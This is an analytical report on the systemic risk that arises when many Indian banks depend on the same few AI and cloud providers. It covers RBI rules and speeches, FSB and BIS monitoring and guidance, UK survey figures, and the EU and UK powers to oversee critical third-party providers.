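The RBI issued the final Guidance on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that the Guidance calls for board-approved frameworks and for independent validation of models from outside providers. The paragraph numbers and wording here come from the June draft, and the final version may differ. In the draft, the RBI said it might issue further requirements for AI models later.

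### RBI statements after Das

On 11 August 2026, Das's successor as governor, Sanjay Malhotra, urged banks to adopt AI responsibly and to shape its use deliberately instead of letting it evolve by default, IANS (2026) reported. He wanted them to see AI as something to use responsibly, not only as a danger, according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. Both outlets led with his case for wider access to credit.

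Jain's speech of September 2026 is still the clearest statement on shared suppliers since Das left. His concern was much the same as Das's, but he named errors as well as outages.

### The exposure that no single bank can see

The 2025 Directions refer to the whole sector once, in paragraph 22(x), which requires banks to guard against concentration and systemic risk, especially when the "overall banking industry has considerable exposure to one service provider". But this paragraph is in the chapter on outsourcing financial services, and the IT chapter does not adopt it. Paragraph 62, which governs IT, only requires a bank to assess its own arrangements.

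Moving paragraph 22(x) into the IT chapter would not help much, because a bank can rarely tell which providers its competitors use. A bank that left a popular provider would also pay the whole cost of switching but share the benefit of a slightly less concentrated sector with other banks.

Exit plans have a similar weakness. If twenty banks use one AI provider and each names the same second company as its replacement, that company might not be able to take on all twenty at once. An inspector reading any one of the plans might still reasonably approve it.

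The RBI is better placed to see this because every commercial bank must keep a central database of its IT outsourcing that supervisors can consult. The RBI could gather these records, match the names of the providers and the cloud services they run on, and count how many critical services depend on each. It could then ask the most exposed banks to maintain a working fallback, or run an exercise in which they all lose the same provider at once.

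The count would miss any rented model that a bank classed as subscription software. The model inventories described in the June draft could fill that gap, but the draft does not require banks to send them to the RBI.

The RBI can also oversee providers through their contracts with banks. Paragraph 69 says each IT outsourcing contract must let the RBI inspect the provider and its subcontractors, and must require the provider to follow RBI directions about the outsourced service. Paragraph 89 extends the right of inspection to providers based abroad. An inspector might find a badly configured server before an attacker does, which would protect every bank that uses it.

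These rights depend on the contract and cover only the outsourced service. If a foreign AI provider refused to cooperate, the RBI's most practical option would be to order the bank to stop using it. That threat is credible when one bank is involved, but if most large banks relied on the same provider for payments, carrying it out could cause the disruption the RBI was trying to prevent. This is one reason some authorities abroad have sought powers over the providers themselves.

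## How the FSB and the BIS describe and measure the same risk

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, including India, to watch for risks to the world's financial system. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) provides banking services to central banks, does research and hosts committees of regulators. Neither can give orders to commercial banks, and their recommendations take effect only if national authorities such as the RBI adopt them.

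The FSB and the BIS had both raised the problem before Das did in October 2024. In a 2017 report on AI, the FSB warned that dependence on third parties could create systemically important companies that financial regulators do not oversee. The BIS noted in the AI chapter of its June 2024 Annual Economic Report that only a few companies supply the most advanced language models, and that a failure at one of them would put the institutions relying on it at risk.

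### From a dominant supplier to systemic risk

On 14 November 2024, a month after Das's speech, the FSB published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. In its press release, the FSB (2024) named third-party dependencies, market correlations, cyber risk and model risk as weaknesses that AI could amplify. It thought existing rules dealt with many of these weaknesses but might need more work.

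The FSB set out the reasoning more fully in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025). It considers whether a service is critical, how few companies provide it, how easily users could replace it, and how much the institutions relying on it matter to the financial system. A service is critical if its failure could significantly impair an institution's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal obligations.

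None of these features necessarily threatens the system alone, but they are dangerous when they combine in one failure. Das mentioned heavy reliance and a market with few suppliers, but he did not discuss how easily banks could switch suppliers.

The FSB also warned that using too many providers can make a bank's systems hard to manage.

In 2025, the FSB thought financial institutions made little use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in critical work. By June 2026, it reported that AI adoption appeared to have accelerated since 2024. Banks were still cautious about using AI for core financial decisions, according to the consultation draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

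### Why a few companies supply generative AI

The FSB takes its account of the supply chain from *The AI supply chain* (2025), a BIS paper by Leonardo Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti that presents their own views rather than an official BIS position. The paper divides the supply chain into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. The FSB considers chips the most concentrated layer, and a few global companies also control cloud computing.

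High fixed costs are one reason there are few AI providers. A company must spend heavily to train a leading model before it has any customers, but serving each additional customer is cheap by comparison. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving each bank costs $1 million. A company with ten customers must recover $101 million from each, while a company with a thousand must recover only $2 million. The smaller company cannot match that price without losing money.

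Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, could narrow the gap. They use more computing power for each answer, but a company can build one from an existing model at a lower initial cost. If that cost were $100 million and each bank cost $5 million to serve, the company with ten customers would need $15 million from each and the company with a thousand would need $5.1 million. The small company's disadvantage would fall from about fifty to one to about three to one. The FSB thought reasoning models might attract new competitors, but the skill and infrastructure needed could still keep the market concentrated.

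Data can strengthen the companies that are already ahead, because a popular service collects more data, which its owner can use to improve the service and attract more users. This effect is probably weaker in banking, where a contract may forbid the provider from training its models on the bank's data.

The largest technology companies also sell several layers together. According to the FSB, they may bundle their services or set prices that discourage customers from using other companies' technology. A bank that already keeps its data in one company's cloud may find that company's AI model the cheapest and quickest to install. If the bank then uses both, leaving becomes more expensive.

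Open-weight models make it easier for banks to avoid relying on a few AI providers. The FSB counted six openly licensed models among the top 25 on a public leaderboard on 1 July 2025.

### What authorities can and cannot count

In early 2025 the FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents were collecting data on AI use, but few were assessing how critical the AI services were. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was studying in depth how easily banks could replace those services.

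It proposed indicators for each part of the problem:

| Question | Indicators proposed by the FSB | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the service critical? | Registers of critical AI services and their providers | Authorities mostly rely on institutions' own ratings |
| Do many services depend on one company? | Number of critical services supported by one provider or a closely connected group | Banks know little about their suppliers' suppliers |
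| Can users replace it? | Time and cost of switching, and number of competitive providers | Few authorities appear to collect this |
| Would its failure affect the system? | Share of sector assets held by institutions that use outside AI for critical operations | Authorities must match AI records with financial data |

The FSB also suggests assessing replaceability by comparing models' prices and performance on public leaderboards. This comparison is a useful first check, but it leaves out the time a bank needs to test and adjust a new model.

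The FSB also found that institutions use inconsistent definitions. When they adapt a model they have bought, some report it as "third-party" and others as "internally developed". Two banks using the same model could therefore give opposite answers about whether they depend on an outside company.

Many surveys are voluntary, so the institutions that answer may not be typical. Fewer than half of the authorities collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. The surveys also generally leave out the AI providers, which are often outside financial regulators' reach.

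The FSB recommends looking beyond traditional outsourcing, because banks often use pre-trained models without a formal contract with their developers. This applies to India, where a rented model may fall outside the outsourcing rules.

### The British figures on concentration

Some of the best public figures come from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, with answers from 118 firms. The FSB reports that third parties implemented 33% of the AI uses in the survey, up from 17% in 2022.

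The authorities also asked firms to name their top three providers of cloud services, models and data. The three most frequently named model providers accounted for 44% of all model providers named, up from 18% two years earlier. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of all cloud providers named.

These percentages do not directly show how many firms depend on each company. The published 44% share of mentions for the top three model providers could mean that each serves about 15% of firms or 44% of them, depending on how many providers each firm names. If 100 firms each named one, the top three would receive 44 of 100 mentions, an average of about 15 each. If each firm named three, the top three would receive 132 of 300 mentions, an average of 44 each.

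The figures do not measure how important the work is either. A large bank that sends all its card payments through a model and a small broker that uses one to summarise meetings each add one mention. The figures also do not show whether the firms could switch providers in an hour or would need six months.

The firms rated about 16% of the third-party uses as highly material. Since third parties implemented a third of all uses, only about 5% of the total were both third-party and highly material (0.33 × 0.16). That suggests limited exposure in 2024, although one of those uses could be a major bank's fraud screening. The firms still ranked critical third-party dependencies as the second most important systemic risk from AI, after cybersecurity.

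The Swiss financial regulator FINMA found in 2024 that over 90% of the respondents using AI had chatbots supplied by AI companies. Many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside providers for their AI. These findings do not show how many of the institutions used the same provider.

The British and Swiss figures are two years old, and both the models and banks' use of them have changed a great deal since. The figures are also a poor guide to India, where banks may use different suppliers and use AI for different tasks. No comparable figures on AI providers' shares exist for Indian banks.

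### Guidance for banks and supervisors

The FSB moved from monitoring to advice in 2026. It consulted on a set of sound practices in June and published the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists twelve voluntary practices. The last covers outside AI providers, including supply chain concentration and business continuity.

The June draft gave more detail, saying that a bank using outside AI for important, high-risk work should have an exit strategy, such as a second provider or staff who can do the work by hand. The bank should also ask how its provider manages risks further down the supply chain, for example how it has tested its ability to cope with a severe shortage of chips or energy.

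Like India's rules, most of this advice is limited to how each institution manages concentration within its own business or group. The FSB goes further by suggesting that institutions explore joint tests and exercises with AI providers, which could show whether the institutions all rely on the same backup.

Andrew Bailey (2026), chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, warned on 31 August about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. He asked financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for disruption across several firms or "shared technology dependencies" at once, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. His most immediate worry, however, was cyber risk. Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*,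 reports that safe adoption of AI will remain on the FSB's agenda in 2027.

At the BIS, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes global standards for banks, which national authorities put into their own rules. In July 2024 it consulted on principles for managing third-party risk, and it finalised them in December 2025. The draft contained nine principles for banks and three for supervisors. Under the draft, supervisors should look for systemic risks where many banks depend on the same provider, and work with authorities in other sectors and countries. The principles cover third parties in general, so they apply to AI providers without a separate AI rule.

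In a December 2024 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that helps train supervisors, Juan Carlos Crisanto and colleagues concluded that existing rules already address most of the risks of AI in finance, but that supervisors might need to give more guidance in some areas, including third-party providers. These views are their own. In June 2025 the institute also published a short executive summary of the FSB's 2024 report (BIS, 2025). The summary is not independent support for Das, because the analysis is the FSB's.

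### Where Das agrees with them and where he differs

Das, the FSB and the BIS agree on the basic argument, and none of them estimates how likely such a failure is.

Das's AI warning left out the risk that similar models will make institutions act alike, though in 2022 he had raised a related concern about lenders using similar methods to assess borrowers. If many investment firms use the same model to interpret bad news, they may all try to sell the same bonds at once and push the price down further, even if no system fails.

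The FSB has found little evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect markets. It cites a paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors were using ChatGPT for its outages to affect the market, but it does not establish that ChatGPT had been leading them to make the same trades.

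Das also did not mention the lack of data, to which the FSB devotes much of its 2025 work.

Das emphasised bargaining power more than the FSB does. His advice that banks should not let Bigtech "ride on them" is about who sets the terms, even when nothing has gone wrong. The FSB covers part of this when it discusses bundling, switching costs and the limited information that providers give banks, but it treats these mainly as obstacles to managing risk. It also credits large providers with improving banks' cyber security and resilience. Das's position is closer to that of a competition authority, though he proposed no competition measures.

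### Supervising the providers directly

The European Union and the United Kingdom have gone further than guidance by giving financial regulators powers over critical third parties, the providers so widely used by financial firms that their failure could threaten the financial system.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks to keep registers of their technology contracts and report them to their supervisors. The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, use this information to decide which providers are critical. Their criteria are much the same as the FSB's: how much damage a provider's failure would do, which institutions rely on it, whether they use it for important functions, and how easily they could replace it.

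In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, which names 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as India's Tata Consultancy Services, but no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. DORA's definition of technology services is broad enough to cover AI developers, so the authorities could add them if banks came to rely on them heavily. A bank that uses a model through a listed company's cloud already has some protection because overseers can examine the cloud service, but they have much less access to the company that trained the model.

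One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each listed provider. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. A provider that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The provider does not have to follow the recommendations, but it must explain a refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or stop using the provider's service.

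The British rules took effect in January 2025 under a 2023 law. The Treasury chooses which providers the rules cover, and the Bank of England and the FCA oversee the services those providers supply to financial firms. The regulators can set resilience requirements, issue directions and ultimately restrict a provider from serving the sector. The Treasury can designate AI companies, but a year after the rules began it had not designated any company. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the delay and urged the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud providers.

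One objection to these regimes is their cost. Critical providers in the EU must pay for their own oversight and for the work of answering regulators, and they may pass these costs on to banks. The burden seems easier to justify for a cloud company serving thousands of institutions than for a young AI company with few customers in finance. Regulators can limit this problem by designating only the largest providers as critical.

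Jurisdiction is harder to deal with. Most of the leading AI and cloud companies are American, and a European overseer can inspect a data centre in Virginia only if the provider consents and the local authorities do not object. DORA partly addresses this by barring financial institutions from using a critical provider based outside the EU unless the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation. However, the engineers and computers that run the service may remain outside the EU. A provider could also face overlapping demands from several countries unless their regulators coordinate.

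Banks might also treat official oversight as a guarantee and check the provider less carefully. British rules forbid designated companies from suggesting that regulators have endorsed them, and both regimes leave banks responsible for their own outsourcing. These safeguards help, but a bank choosing between two similar providers may still prefer the supervised one. If enough banks do so, supervision will increase concentration, though it also makes the provider more reliable.

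Supervision of this kind makes a shared failure less likely but does not give banks another provider to use if their own fails. The main advantage for India would be the power to question a provider without going through each bank's contract. A weakness that European inspectors find in a global cloud service may also affect Indian banks, but the RBI would need an information-sharing agreement with the European authorities to learn about it promptly.
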